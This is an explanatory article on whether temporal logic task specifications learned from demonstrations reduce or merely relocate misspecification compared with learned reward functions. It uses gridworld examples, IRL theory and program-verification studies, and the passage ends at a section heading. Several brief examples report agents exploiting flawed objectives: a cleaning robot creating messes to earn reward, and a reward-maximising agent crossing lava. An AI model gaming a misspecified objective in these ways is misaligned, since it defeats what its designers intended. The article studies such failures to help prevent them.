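# Does Explicit Logical Task Structure Reduce Misspecification or Relocate It?

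## What is a temporal logic specification, and how is one learned from demonstrations?

A temporal logic specification is a formula that defines which ways of carrying out a task are acceptable. Temporal logic adds operators about time, such as "always", "eventually" and "until", to the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not". A single formula can therefore describe a sequence of events, such as visiting the kitchen and then the office while staying out of the lab throughout. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced the best-known version, linear temporal logic (LTL), in 1977 for checking computer programs, and roboticists later adopted it for describing tasks to machines. In 2017 and 2018, several research groups published methods for learning the formula from demonstrations, which are recordings of someone doing the task.

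Machines more commonly learn a reward function from demonstrations than a formula. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action, and the machine tries to maximise the total. Both formulas and reward functions can be misspecified, meaning that the behaviour they specify differs from the behaviour the person wants. Supporters of formulas argue that they are safer than rewards because people can read, combine and check them. Critics answer that the mistakes move into choices that someone has to make before any formula exists.

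### States, traces and propositions

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) explains its method using a robot that moves north, south, east or west over a grid of tiles. Some tiles have a colour. Yellow tiles recharge the robot, red ones are lava, blue ones are water, and brown ones are places to dry off. The robot has to reach a yellow tile without touching a red one. If it steps on a blue tile, it has to step on a brown one before going to a yellow one.

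The state is the situation at one moment, here the tile the robot is on. A trace is the sequence of states in one run of the task, together with the action taken in each. If S is the set of states, A the set of actions and τ the length of a run, then (S × A)^τ is the set of all traces of that length, and a specification is a subset of it. A specification can be treated as a reward of 1 for any trace in the subset and 0 for any other, as long as the reward attaches to the whole run and not to single steps. Two tasks are easy to combine, because the traces that satisfy both are the intersection of the two subsets.

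Whole runs matter because the robot's task depends on history. Standing on a yellow tile is right if the robot is dry and wrong if it is wet, and the tile's colour does not show whether the robot is wet. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues count two bits of memory for the drying rule, one for whether the robot is wet and one for whether it has ever recharged while wet. The usual reward function is Markovian, meaning it depends only on the current state and action, so it cannot express the rule unless someone adds that memory to the state.

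A formula refers to states through its smallest parts, propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the robot is on a red tile". The labelling function takes a state and returns the propositions that are true in it. Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), in *LTL2Action*, suggest thinking of it as a collection of event detectors that fire when their propositions hold. In the gridworld, a colour sensor is enough. For "the robot is at a safe distance from a human", an example from a robotics tutorial by Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, the detector has to track people as well as the robot.

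As Tumova and colleagues point out, the labelling function divides the robot's possible states into groups with identical labels. No formula over those propositions can distinguish between two states in the same group. If the only propositions are the four colours, for example, a yellow tile in the corner is equivalent to a yellow tile in the middle.

Someone also has to decide what counts as one step. Tumova and colleagues describe three conventions for a robot moving through continuous space: a new step starts whenever the labels change, whenever the robot enters a new cell of a map, or at fixed time intervals. The choice changes what the operator "next" means. "After the kitchen, next the meeting room" is a sensible instruction if a step lasts until the labels change. If the robot reads its labels ten times a second, the same formula requires it to be in the meeting room a tenth of a second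 after it was in the kitchen.

### The operators

Pnueli's logic applies to infinite traces, but demonstrations are finite, so most work on learning from them uses a version for finite traces. The table follows the compact definitions of that version in *Tempus fugit* (Bisping, Loch and colleagues, 2026). Each trace lists the colour of the tile under the robot at each step, with "plain" for a tile that has no colour. The symbol ¬ means "not". The four future operators are evaluated forward from the first step of the trace, and the three past operators are evaluated backward from the last.

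| Operator | Example | True when | Satisfied by | Not satisfied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always (G) | G ¬red | no step is red | plain, blue, plain | plain, red, plain |
| eventually (F) | F yellow | some step is yellow | plain, plain, yellow | plain, blue, plain |
| next (X) | X blue | the second step is blue | plain, blue, plain | blue, plain, plain |
| until (U) | ¬yellow U brown | a brown step comes, with no yellow before it | blue, brown, yellow | blue, yellow, brown |
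| historically (H) | H ¬red | no step so far was red | plain, blue, yellow | red, plain, yellow |
| once (P) | P blue | some step so far was blue | blue, plain, yellow | plain, plain, yellow |
| since (S) | ¬blue S brown | there was a brown step, with no blue after it | blue, brown, yellow | brown, blue, yellow |

Many authors draw a box for "always", a diamond for "eventually" and a circle for "next". "Always", "eventually", "historically" and "once" all include the present step. "Until" is stricter than in everyday English. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), who studied how people misunderstand LTL, explain "x until y" as requiring both that y eventually holds and that x holds up to that point. A robot that always avoids yellow but never reaches brown therefore fails "¬yellow U brown". Similarly, "since" requires that the brown step has happened.

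Signal temporal logic (STL) is related to LTL but describes continuous measurements. Its basic statements are inequalities, such as "the distance to the wall is at least half a metre", and its operators have explicit time intervals, as in "always during the next ten seconds". STL also defines a number, called robustness, that measures how far a trace is from the border between satisfying and violating a formula.

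### The charging task as a formula

With ∧ for "and" and ⇒ for "if … then", the gridworld task becomes:

(H ¬red ∧ P yellow) ∧ H((yellow ∧ P blue) ⇒ (¬blue S brown))

The robot's run satisfies the task if the formula is true at the last step. "H ¬red" means that the robot has not been on red at any step so far, and "P yellow" means that it has been on yellow at some step so far. The rest begins with H, so the conditional inside the brackets has to hold at every step of the run. The conditional means that if the robot is on yellow now and has been on blue at some point, then it has been on brown and has not been on blue since.

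The run plain, blue, brown, yellow satisfies the formula. So does plain, yellow, because the robot never gets wet. The run plain, blue, yellow fails because the robot charges while wet, and blue, brown, blue, yellow fails because the robot dries off but gets wet again before charging. The run blue, yellow, brown, yellow also fails. The robot is dry on its last visit to the charger, but the outer H also covers the first visit, when it was wet, so no later step can make the run satisfy the formula.

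Writing the drying rule with future operators, as G(blue ⇒ (¬yellow U brown)), changes its meaning. This version requires that whenever the robot is on blue, it stay off yellow until it reaches brown. Suppose a robot charges while dry, then steps into the water and stops there. The past-tense formula accepts this run because the robot never charged while wet, but the future-tense formula rejects it because "until" requires the robot to reach brown, and it never does.

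### Two ways to turn demonstrations into an objective

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from demonstrations and looks for a reward function that explains them. Typically the designer picks some features of the situation, such as "on red" and "on yellow", and the learner has to find a weight for each. Many sets of weights will fit (with a weight of zero on everything, all behaviour is equally good), so the method needs a principle for choosing among them. The maximum-entropy version, as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) presents it, assumes that a demonstrator produces a trace ξ with probability

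Pr(ξ) = exp(w · f(ξ)) / Z(w),

where f(ξ) is the total of each feature along the trace, w is the list of weights, and Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all possible traces, which makes the probabilities add up to one. A trace whose total reward is one unit higher is about 2.7 times as likely. The learner then adjusts w to make the recorded demonstrations as probable as possible. The rule for adjusting it is simple: compare how often each feature occurs in the demonstrations with how often the current weights predict it. Suppose the demonstrators never touch red, and the current weights predict 0.4 red tiles per run. The learner lowers the weight on red and tries again, until prediction and record agree. The result is a reward function that an agent can maximise on this grid or another one, though when Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues removed one charging tile from theirs, the reward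 they had learned led the agent into the lava.

Specification inference takes the same input but outputs a specification. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues define the problem in terms of a model M of how the world responds to actions, a collection X of demonstrated traces, and a set Φ of candidate specifications. The solution is the candidate φ that maximizes Pr(φ | M, X), the probability that the teacher was demonstrating φ, given the model and the traces.

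Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, point out that a formula that is true of everything fits any set of demonstrations perfectly, so fitting the demonstrations is not enough. They therefore look for short formulas that fit the demonstrator's behaviour better than they fit random behaviour. They measure fit by counting the time steps that would have to be skipped for a trace to satisfy the formula, with later steps counting for less, so that a single lapse is penalised less than constant violation. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also compare the demonstrator with random actions, using a probability rule.

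Other papers set the problem up differently. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) starts from a common form in which the learner receives good and bad examples and has to find the smallest formula that separates them within an allowed share of errors. *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues) uses only good examples, including demonstrations of setting a dinner table, and computes a probability for each of many candidate formulas instead of returning just one.

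### From intent to behaviour

Between what a person has in mind and what the machine finally does, the formula route has six steps.

1. Someone chooses the propositions. In the gridworld these are the four colours. In a navigation task that Shah and colleagues use, they include "the agent is close to this point of interest", "the agent has entered this threat's avoidance zone" and "this point is accessible".
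2. Someone builds the detectors that make up the labelling function. Shah and colleagues assume that the right propositions and labelling functions are already there. Fahim and colleagues allow for sensor faults, and treat each recorded trace as one of several that may really have occurred.
3. Someone fixes a grammar, the rules for which formulas the learner may consider at all. The grammar in the gridworld experiment yields 930 candidates, after the removal of those that no run could satisfy. Shah and colleagues use a template with three parts: conditions that must always hold, subtasks that the agent must eventually complete, and an order among the subtasks.
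4. Someone sets a prior and a model of the demonstrator. The prior is the probability of each formula before the learner has seen any demonstration. Shah and colleagues, for example, include each candidate condition and each candidate subtask with probability 0.8. The model of the demonstrator gives the probability of a trace if a certain formula is the true one, and so determines how heavily a failed demonstration counts against a formula.
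5. A program infers the formula. The gridworld robot already had "H ¬red ∧ P yellow" in its memory and received five demonstrations of the complete task. After about 95 seconds the search returned the drying rule, exactly as it stands in the formula above, and the robot joined it to the old requirement with an "and".
6. A program turns the formula into something that a planner or a learner can pursue.

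The usual device for the last step is an automaton, a machine that reads the labels one step at a time and tracks the task's progress with a few internal states. For the charging task, five states are enough: dry and uncharged, wet and uncharged, dry and charged, wet and charged, and failed. Blue moves the machine from dry to wet, and brown moves it back. Yellow moves it from uncharged to charged if the robot is dry and to failed if the robot is wet. Red always moves it to failed, and it never leaves that state. A run satisfies the formula if the machine ends in one of the two charged states.

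A formula with many parts can need a far larger machine. *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* (Hausmann, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the known bounds for finite traces. The number of states in the machine can grow exponentially with the length of a formula that uses only past operators, and doubly exponentially for one that uses future operators.

A planner pairs each position in the world with each state of the automaton and searches the combined graph. Tumova and colleagues describe the procedure for tasks that go on forever, such as patrolling. The planner looks for a path that leads into a loop containing an accepting state, and takes the robot's actions from it. If the model of the world is deterministic and no such path exists, no plan can satisfy the formula.

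A reinforcement learner, which improves by trial and error, needs rewards instead of a graph search. *Reward Machines* (2020) defines an automaton that reads the output of the labelling function and gives a numerical reward at each transition. *Skill Machines* (2022) describes how to translate several restricted forms of LTL, including the finite-trace form, into an automaton that gives a reward of 1 for transitions that complete the task and 0 for all others. The learner needs both the automaton's state and the world's state as input, because otherwise the same move on the same tile would sometimes be rewarded and sometimes not.

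Vaezipoor and colleagues get the same effect by rewriting the formula as the agent acts, so that the agent always sees what remains of its instruction. Once the agent has stood on a red square, "reach red, and after that green" becomes "reach green". The agent receives a reward of 1 when the remaining formula becomes true, −1 when it becomes false, and 0 until then. Some formulas, such as "always, at some later time, green", can't be confirmed or refuted by any finite run, so an agent given one of them would receive 0 at every step.

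## What is the difference between reducing an error and moving it?

A robot can satisfy a formula perfectly and still do the wrong thing if the formula is wrong. Critics say that switching from rewards to formulas only changes where the mistake happens. Testing that claim requires a definition of a mistake that applies to both, and a way to count mistakes before and after the switch.

### Two kinds of error

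Let I be the set of traces the person would accept, and φ the set of traces that satisfy the formula. The formula is correct if the sets are identical. Excess permission is the set φ \ I, the traces the formula accepts but the person would reject. Excess restriction is the set I \ φ, the traces the formula rejects but the person would accept. A formula can have both errors.

Before the five demonstrations, the charging robot's formula was only "never on red, and on yellow at some point". It has excess permission because it accepts the run "plain, blue, yellow", in which the robot charges while wet. The future-tense version of the drying rule rejects a run in which the robot charges while dry and then stops in the water. If the person doesn't mind that run, rejecting it is excess restriction.

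Much of the recent argument about moving errors comes from program verification, where someone writes a formula for what a program should output and a computer proves that the program meets it. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, define the two errors in the same way, but with sets of inputs and outputs instead of traces. They call a formula "sound" if it allows only behaviour that the user intends, and "complete" if it allows all of that behaviour. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, swaps these terms, so an "unsound" formula has excess permission in Dai and colleagues' usage and excess restriction in Lahiri's.

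These definitions assume that I exists, but sometimes it doesn't. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The answer could be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4, and a person who has never thought about it may not have a view. *Specifications Don't Exist*, from the formal verification company Galois, argues that outside a few domains nobody could write a precise and coherent specification, and gives web browsers and word processors as examples. The charging task is much simpler than a web browser, but someone still has to decide whether stopping in the water is acceptable, and until they do, a formula can't be right or wrong about that run.

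### Why counting misjudged traces misleads

An obvious way to measure misspecification is the share of traces that the formula gets wrong. Suppose a formula accepts 100 traces, of which the person wants 90. If the robot picked one at random, one run in ten would fail. But a planner picks the cheapest trace, for example the shortest, and if the cheapest is one of the ten unwanted traces, every run fails. Another formula could accept 50 unwanted traces and never cause a failure, because its cheapest trace is a wanted one. In symbols, the planner chooses

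ξ* = argmin c(ξ) over all ξ in φ,

where c is the cost, and the run fails exactly when ξ* is not in I.

When a specification leaves out a requirement, the trace that takes the least effort is often an unwanted one, because meeting a requirement tends to take extra effort. For example, drying off takes a detour, so if water lies between the robot and the charger, a robot without the drying rule goes straight through the water.

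The two kinds of error also differ in how visible they are. If φ lies entirely inside I, and the robot can achieve at least one trace in φ, then the planner's choice is acceptable whatever the costs are. Excess restriction on its own leads to needless detours or to no plan at all, which someone will probably notice. With excess permission, the planner reports success even when its choice is unacceptable. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tests how well AI models write specifications for programs. One task was to pair up numbers so that the two numbers in each pair share no common factor greater than 1. One model's specification checked only that the two numbers were not both even, so it accepted the pair 3 and 6. The paper calls such specifications "particularly dangerous" because a wrong program could pass formal verification.

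A reward function ranks traces rather than dividing them into accepted and rejected ones, and what matters is which trace ranks highest. A fair comparison with formulas therefore has to test behaviour, by having the same agent pursue each objective and counting the runs that the person rejects.

### Fewer errors, or errors that are easier to catch?

"Formulas are safer" can mean that a formula contains fewer errors than the reward function someone would otherwise have used, that its errors are easier to find, or that they are easier to repair once found. Each of these can be true while the others are false.

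Suppose an objective starts with n errors, people find each one with probability d, and they repair each one they find with probability r. If repairs cause no new errors, the expected number left is

n(1 − dr).

Moving errors to a place where people catch more of them effectively reduces them. Suppose a reward function starts with 20 errors and people find and fix 10% of them, which leaves 18. If a formula also starts with 20 errors but people find and fix 60% of them, 8 are left. Even if the formula started with 30, only 12 would be left. But if people caught only 5% of the errors in formulas, moving 20 errors there would leave 19, one more than in the reward function.

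Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, makes this kind of argument about software. He expects AI to take over writing proofs, after which "the challenge will move to correctly defining the specification". He still counts this as progress, because writing a specification is much easier than writing a proof. (The proof for one 8,700-line operating system kernel took 20 person-years.) But his point is about effort, and less effort means fewer errors only if people use some of the time they save for checking. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study of an online banking system, addresses errors more directly. It argues that engineers catch design flaws in the specification, "where they are cheap", instead of in the code.

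An audit of a test set called CLEVER shows why the different meanings of "safer" need separate answers. CLEVER contains 161 programming problems, each with a formal specification written by a person. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had three AI systems work through the problems and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of them. The creators of CLEVER accepted every finding and are correcting the specifications for the next release. Writing the requirements formally had not kept errors out, but people could find and repair them with the right tools. The number they found depended heavily on the tool, as an earlier automated test had flagged only 18 problems.

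### The argument for formulas

The case for formulas has four premises:

1. A formula has an exact meaning.
2. People can read it.
3. Readers notice when it differs from what they want.
4. Someone then fixes it.

If all four hold, fewer errors reach the machine.

A temporal logic formula has an exact meaning, and Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) build their method on this in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*. They worry about hand-made rewards, such as one given to an office robot for each mess it cleans up, so that the robot learns to make messes first. They propose that the designer write the task in temporal logic and let a program derive the reward from the formula, so the designer no longer has to invent numbers. But an exact meaning only guarantees that φ is well defined, not that it equals I. A designer who forgot to rule out making messes would get a formula that permits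 it.

Many authors claim that people can read formulas. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues describe the rules for combining specifications as "typically easy to interpret", and Kasenberg and Scheutz put "interpretable" in their title. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched the literature from 2012 to 2022 for the evidence behind such claims. They found 25 papers claiming that people can interpret temporal logic specifications. Three cited relevant social science, and none of the 25 had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

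A reader who understands every symbol in a formula may still miss an error. In *STL*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification matches what people want. They point out that authors almost never explain why formulas should help with validation. They suggest the likely reasoning is that people will understand a formula if its symbols refer to meaningful things and it is short enough to examine. But a formula is invalid if even one unwanted behaviour satisfies it, and readers have to think of that behaviour themselves because the formula doesn't list it. In both groups' experiments, readers often failed to do so.

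The best support for the last premise is mathematical. Joining a new formula ψ to the old formula φ with "and", as in the charging robot example, leaves φ ∩ ψ, which is a subset of φ. The repair may therefore prohibit too much, but it can't permit anything that the old formula prohibited. Loosening a formula with "or" may permit too much, but it can't prohibit anything new. Adding reward functions together gives no such guarantee. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues warn that the resulting behaviour can vary wildly with the scale of each reward and with how much the agent discounts the future. The guarantee for formulas is only useful if someone has noticed that the formula needs repairing, so most of the uncertainty in the case for formulas is about whether readers will notice errors.

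### The argument that errors only move

The case against has three premises:

1. Every step before the formula requires someone to make a choice.
2. A wrong choice is invisible in the finished formula.
3. A machine that optimises exactly will exploit it.

If all three hold, the error reaches the robot's behaviour although the formula looks fine.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) criticises proposals to prove that an AI system is safe according to a safety specification and a model of the world. Hatfield-Dodds objects that "you've just moved it around a bit", because someone now has to show that the model matches the real world. Dai and colleagues write that checking AI-written code against a specification "only relocates the trust problem" if an AI system wrote the specification too. Neither source is about formulas learned from demonstrations, but the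 reasoning applies to them too.

Using formulas requires people to make choices first, such as the charging robot's propositions and grammar, but so does learning a reward function. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows this for people who don't always act rationally. Someone who skilfully pursues a goal behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and gets everything wrong. More data can't separate the two explanations, and preferring simpler ones doesn't reliably pick the sensible one. The learner needs assumptions about what people tend to want and how rational they are, and these "are not learned from observations". The need for human choices is therefore no reason to prefer rewards to formulas.

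Only some wrong choices are visible in the formula. If the robot's sensor reads shallow water as plain floor, the formula the robot follows is identical to the correct one, so reading it won't reveal the problem. If the grammar excluded the right formula, the reader sees only the one chosen instead. Other errors are visible to anyone who looks closely enough. Lahiri describes a specification that an AI model wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it, even if the lists are identical. The first condition should have used "if and only if" instead of "if". The experts missed this error, but an automated test found it.

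Proving properties of the finished formula doesn't help with any of these errors. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and Henniger, 2026) points out that a proof of a narrower property than the one requested "passes every check", because a proof checker has no access to the request.

Greenman and colleagues support the last premise, warning that if a user misunderstands a formula, "the tool will blindly apply this property". But exact optimisation doesn't exploit every error, because the planner will never choose an unwanted trace that scores worse than the wanted ones. The dangerous errors are those that make the specification allow a shortcut it should forbid. Forgetting a requirement often does this, as the water example shows.

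### Is the total amount of error conserved?

A stronger version of the relocation claim is that every error a formula removes in one place comes back in another, so the total number of errors never changes. None of these critics gives an argument for that. They show only that errors remain, which is a much weaker claim.

Dai and colleagues have an AI model write each specification twice, in two artificial languages designed so that the model can't reuse the structure of one version in the other. They accept the specification only if a solver proves that the two versions mean the same thing. Compared with the best alternative method, this raised the proportion of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0% on one set of problems and 42.9% on another. When the two versions disagree, the method accepts neither, so some hidden errors become visible refusals, which is an example of moving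 an error to a better place.

The nearest thing to an argument for conservation comes from machine learning theory. Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, proved that if a learner does well in some situations, it must do equally badly in others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain the result by counting the ways eight kinds of oatmeal could be tasty or not, and the same counting works for traces. Suppose only eight traces are possible, and a person's intent is the set of traces they find acceptable. There are then 2⁸ = 256 possible intents. If the person tells the learner which of the first six traces are acceptable, four possible intents remain. Whatever the learner guesses about the last two traces, it is completely right for one of these intents, half right for two, and completely wrong for one,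 so its average error on those traces is one half, whether it uses formulas, rewards or coin flips.

This average gives all 256 intents the same weight. *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, a reply to Schaffer, accepts the law but argues that it is relevant "only in a uniformly random universe". People's intentions are not uniformly random. Someone who doesn't want the robot in the lava at step three almost certainly doesn't want it there at step four either. Sterkenburg and Grünwald go further, saying that weighting all situations equally amounts to assuming learning is impossible.

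The theorem compares one learner's performance across many intents, while the relocation claim compares two methods for the same intent. It does not imply that an error removed from a reward function must reappear in the colour sensor. It also counts misjudged traces, which is a poor guide to what a planner will do.

Still, no method can learn from data without some built-in bias. Sterkenburg and Grünwald distinguish methods that hide this bias from methods that take it as an explicit input, in the form of a set of hypotheses to choose from. Specification inference belongs to the second group, because someone writes down the grammar before learning starts. This partly supports the critics, because demonstrations can't replace that person's judgement. It also helps the supporters, because other people can read the grammar and object to it.

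### What evidence would decide it

To test whether formulas contain fewer errors, researchers could give the same demonstrations, sensors and planner to a learner that returns a formula and to one that returns a reward function. They would then change the surroundings and have the demonstrators judge the resulting runs. Fewer rejected runs with formulas would support the case for them, and one such result from a fair test would refute conservation. The test would have to include mistakes in the propositions and detectors. An experiment that assumes it has the right propositions, as Shah and colleagues' does, can't show whether errors move into the propositions.

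Testing whether readers find errors more easily in formulas than in reward functions also requires a comparison. Researchers could plant equivalent mistakes in both and ask the same people to look for them. Siu and colleagues compared raw formulas with an English version and a decision tree, but not with a reward function. Their results show that people miss errors in formulas, but not whether people would miss even more in reward functions. To evaluate repairs, researchers should measure how many runs get worse after someone fixes a known error.

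The critics' case would be stronger if most failures came from detectors, missing propositions or the grammar, where reading the formula can't help. It would be stronger still if people approved wrong formulas more readily than wrong reward functions, because then moving an error into a formula would make it more likely to go uncorrected.

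## Which errors of learned reward functions does a formula avoid?

A learned reward function can work well in the environment where the demonstrations took place and fail after a small change to it. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues illustrate this with their gridworld. They removed the water and the drying tiles, so that the robot only had to reach a charger without touching lava, and applied maximum-entropy IRL to the demonstrations. The learner's three features were whether the robot was on red, whether it was on yellow, and whether it was wet. An agent maximising the resulting reward avoided the lava and reached a charger. They then removed the charging tile in the top left corner. With the same reward, the agent's best route now went through lava, although a safe route still existed.

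### How removing a charger leads to lava

The agent in this example has a discount factor of 0.69, so each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 31%. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose that reaching a charger gives a reward of 10 and ends the run, while stepping on lava gives a reward of −1. One three-step route crosses lava on the first step. The original map also has a safe three-step route, but after someone removes a charger, the shortest safe route takes five steps.

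| Map | Safe route earns | Lava route earns | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 × 0.69³ = 3.29 | 10 × 0.69³ − 0.69 = 2.60 | safe route |
| One charger removed | 10 × 0.69⁵ = 1.56 | 10 × 0.69³ − 0.69 = 2.60 | lava route |

The lava is as bad as before, but avoiding it now takes two extra steps, which the agent values at about 1.7. Even one extra step would have been enough, since a safe four-step route earns only 2.27.

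The formula "never on red, and on yellow at some point" rejects the lava route on both maps. A planner compares only the routes that the formula accepts, so it won't choose the lava route however long the detour is.

Not every reward function fails like this. With these numbers, a lava penalty above 2.5 would make the five-step route win. Above 6.9, crossing lava would never be worthwhile, even to reach a charger on the next tile. A discount factor of 0.95 would also make the five-step route win, by 7.74 to 7.62, though a sixth step would reverse the result. With no discounting, the safe route earns 10 and the lava route 9, however long the detour. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues accept that another discount factor would fix their example, but object that adjusting it by hand defeats the purpose of learning the task automatically.

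If the safe route is as short as the lava route, the demonstrations don't determine how large the lava penalty should be. An agent that always takes the best route would avoid lava whether the penalty was 1 or 100, so its behaviour doesn't show how long a detour it would take to avoid lava.

But the comparison with the formula was uneven, because the robot started with the rule about lava and chargers, while IRL had to infer from demonstrations that lava was bad. The example shows that a correct formula still works after a change that breaks a learned reward, but not how often a learner would find that formula.

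### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Several reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and the lava example is one case of this general problem. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Ng and Russell's 2000 paper, which introduced IRL, with recognising the problem. They work out exactly which reward functions explain the same behaviour under three standard models of a demonstrator. One model assumes that the demonstrator always acts optimally. The other two, Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy, assume some randomness.

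The ambiguity is harmless if the demonstrator behaves as one of the two random models predicts and the agent stays in the same environment with the same discount factor. Given enough data, the learned reward then ranks every way of behaving in the same order as the true reward. But Skalse and Abate prove that this guarantee no longer holds if the environment responds differently to the agent's actions.

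Suppose a slippery tile sends a robot left half the time and right half the time. One reward function gives 1 for either side. Another gives 100 for left and −98 for right. Both average 1, so no behaviour on this floor can distinguish them. If someone dries the floor and the robot now always goes right, the first gives 1 and the second gives −98. Because the rewards and penalties can be arbitrarily large, even a shift from 50% to 51% can reverse what the robot does.

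Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem. Suppose a reward function gives the robot a reward of 700 for entering a tile and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. For a demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.70, the later penalty is worth exactly 700, so the two cancel and don't affect behaviour. For an agent with a factor of 0.69, the penalty is worth only 690, so each visit to the tile brings a net gain of 10, as much as charging did in the lava example. Maximum-entropy IRL in its basic form adds up the features of a run without discounting them, so an agent with a factor of 0.69 is already optimising something different from what the learner fitted.

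These are worst cases, because Skalse and Abate show only that the data can't rule out such reward functions, not that a learner will choose one. Their reward functions can also assign a separate value to every move from one state to another, whereas the learner in the lava example could only put weights on three features. That restriction allows far fewer strange rewards, though it didn't keep the robot out of the lava. Skalse and Abate also cite a 2021 finding by Cao and colleagues that combining information from several environments reduces the ambiguity.

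A wrong model of the demonstrator adds further errors. If the learner assumes Boltzmann-rational behaviour, it ranks all possible behaviour correctly only if its sole mistake is about how random the demonstrator is. It still identifies the best behaviour as long as the demonstrator has some chance of taking every action and is most likely to take an optimal one. If the learner instead assumes a perfectly optimal demonstrator, any mistake in that assumption removes both guarantees. Real people depart from these models in known ways. For example, most IRL methods assume that people discount each step of delay by the same factor, but Skalse and Abate cite extensive evidence from behavioural science that they don't.

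Learning a formula from demonstrations involves the same kind of ambiguity. In *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) gave their program a demonstration of a robot going to a mug, then to a coffee machine, then to a goal, while avoiding obstacles. The program returned a formula that put the mug before the coffee machine but not the coffee machine before the goal. The missing rule did not lengthen the best route on that floor plan, so the demonstration gave no evidence for it. On a second floor plan, the demonstrator had to double back to the coffee machine before going to the goal. With both demonstrations, the program found the complete formula.

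This is the lava problem again. If the robot had taken the first formula to the second floor plan, it could have saved distance by visiting the goal before the coffee machine. A learner that infers a formula instead of a reward still needs to see the demonstrator give something up for a requirement. The formula does avoid one part of the problem, because once the learner has found a requirement, changing the discount factor or lengthening a detour can't cancel it.

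### Remembering what happened earlier

Unlike a formula, an ordinary reward function can express the drying rule only if the state includes extra memory. Adding the complete history would work in principle, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. With four colours and plain tiles, a robot could see almost ten million different sequences in ten steps. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues argue that adding history quickly becomes impractical, especially when the learner has to compare hypotheses that depend on different parts of the past.

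If the designer knows what matters, though, the memory can be tiny. Recording whether the robot is wet only doubles the number of states, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues included "is wet" among the features for their IRL learner. The formula learner's advantage is that nobody has to choose this memory in advance, as long as the learner's grammar contains a suitable formula.

Other researchers have extended IRL to tasks with several stages. Chou and colleagues cite methods that learn a sequence of reward functions, one for each stage, but point out that these handle only one fixed order. They also cite methods that learn a reward for a demonstrator who is known to satisfy a given formula. Another option is to combine the world's state with the state of an automaton, as a reward machine does. Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2023), in *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning*,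 object that this makes the learning problem larger. It does, but planners that use LTL formulas usually add an automaton to the state too, so this is a weak reason to prefer formulas.

### Combining tasks without weights

Suppose two teams have each learned a reward function. One gives the robot 10 for charging, and the other subtracts a penalty for charging while wet. Adding the two is meant to make the robot dry off before it charges, but the penalty needed for this depends on the map. At a discount factor of 0.69, the penalty has to be above 5.2 if drying off adds two steps to the direct route through the water, and above 8.9 if it adds six.

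The right penalty also depends on the scale the first team chose. Multiplying a whole reward function by ten doesn't change what an optimal agent does if it has only that task, so the team could equally well have set the reward for charging at 100 instead of 10. But if the reward is 100, a penalty of 9 is far too small, and the robot charges while wet.

Formulas don't need a common scale, because joining two correct ones with "and" accepts exactly the runs that meet both requirements. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues contrast this with methods for combining rewards that guarantee only that the agent comes close to optimising both, which still allows the robot to touch the lava.

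When two satisfiable formulas are joined, there may be no run that satisfies both, for example if the only drying tile is on the far side of the lava and the robot has to cross water first. Mistakes can also accumulate, so a library of slightly overcautious formulas could combine into a task that no robot can do.

### Moving a task to a new place

The most impressive example of transfer is in *Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2022), which used one demonstration recorded in virtual reality. The demonstrator put a can of soup into a box, delivered the box while holding it upright, and then delivered crackers to a second place. The program proposed one formula after another and rejected each one that a more efficient run could satisfy, because a demonstrator who wanted only to satisfy that formula would have taken the more efficient run.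 It rejected 13 formulas before finding the intended one, after about five minutes. The researchers then gave the formula to a physical arm in a room with different furniture and object positions, and the arm completed the task.

The formula carried over to the new room because it referred to facts such as "the soup is grasped" rather than fixed coordinates. But the researchers had supplied all 15 propositions and the cost function, and they used a camera system to find the objects in the new room. A reward function based on the same propositions would also have kept its meaning when the objects moved, so meaningful propositions help with transfer whichever kind of objective someone learns. The reward in the lava example also referred to colours rather than coordinates, but it failed because the agent traded a lava penalty against a delay. Unlike that reward, the formula keeps the same balance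 between its requirements and the length of the route when the layout changes.

### Experiments that count demonstrations

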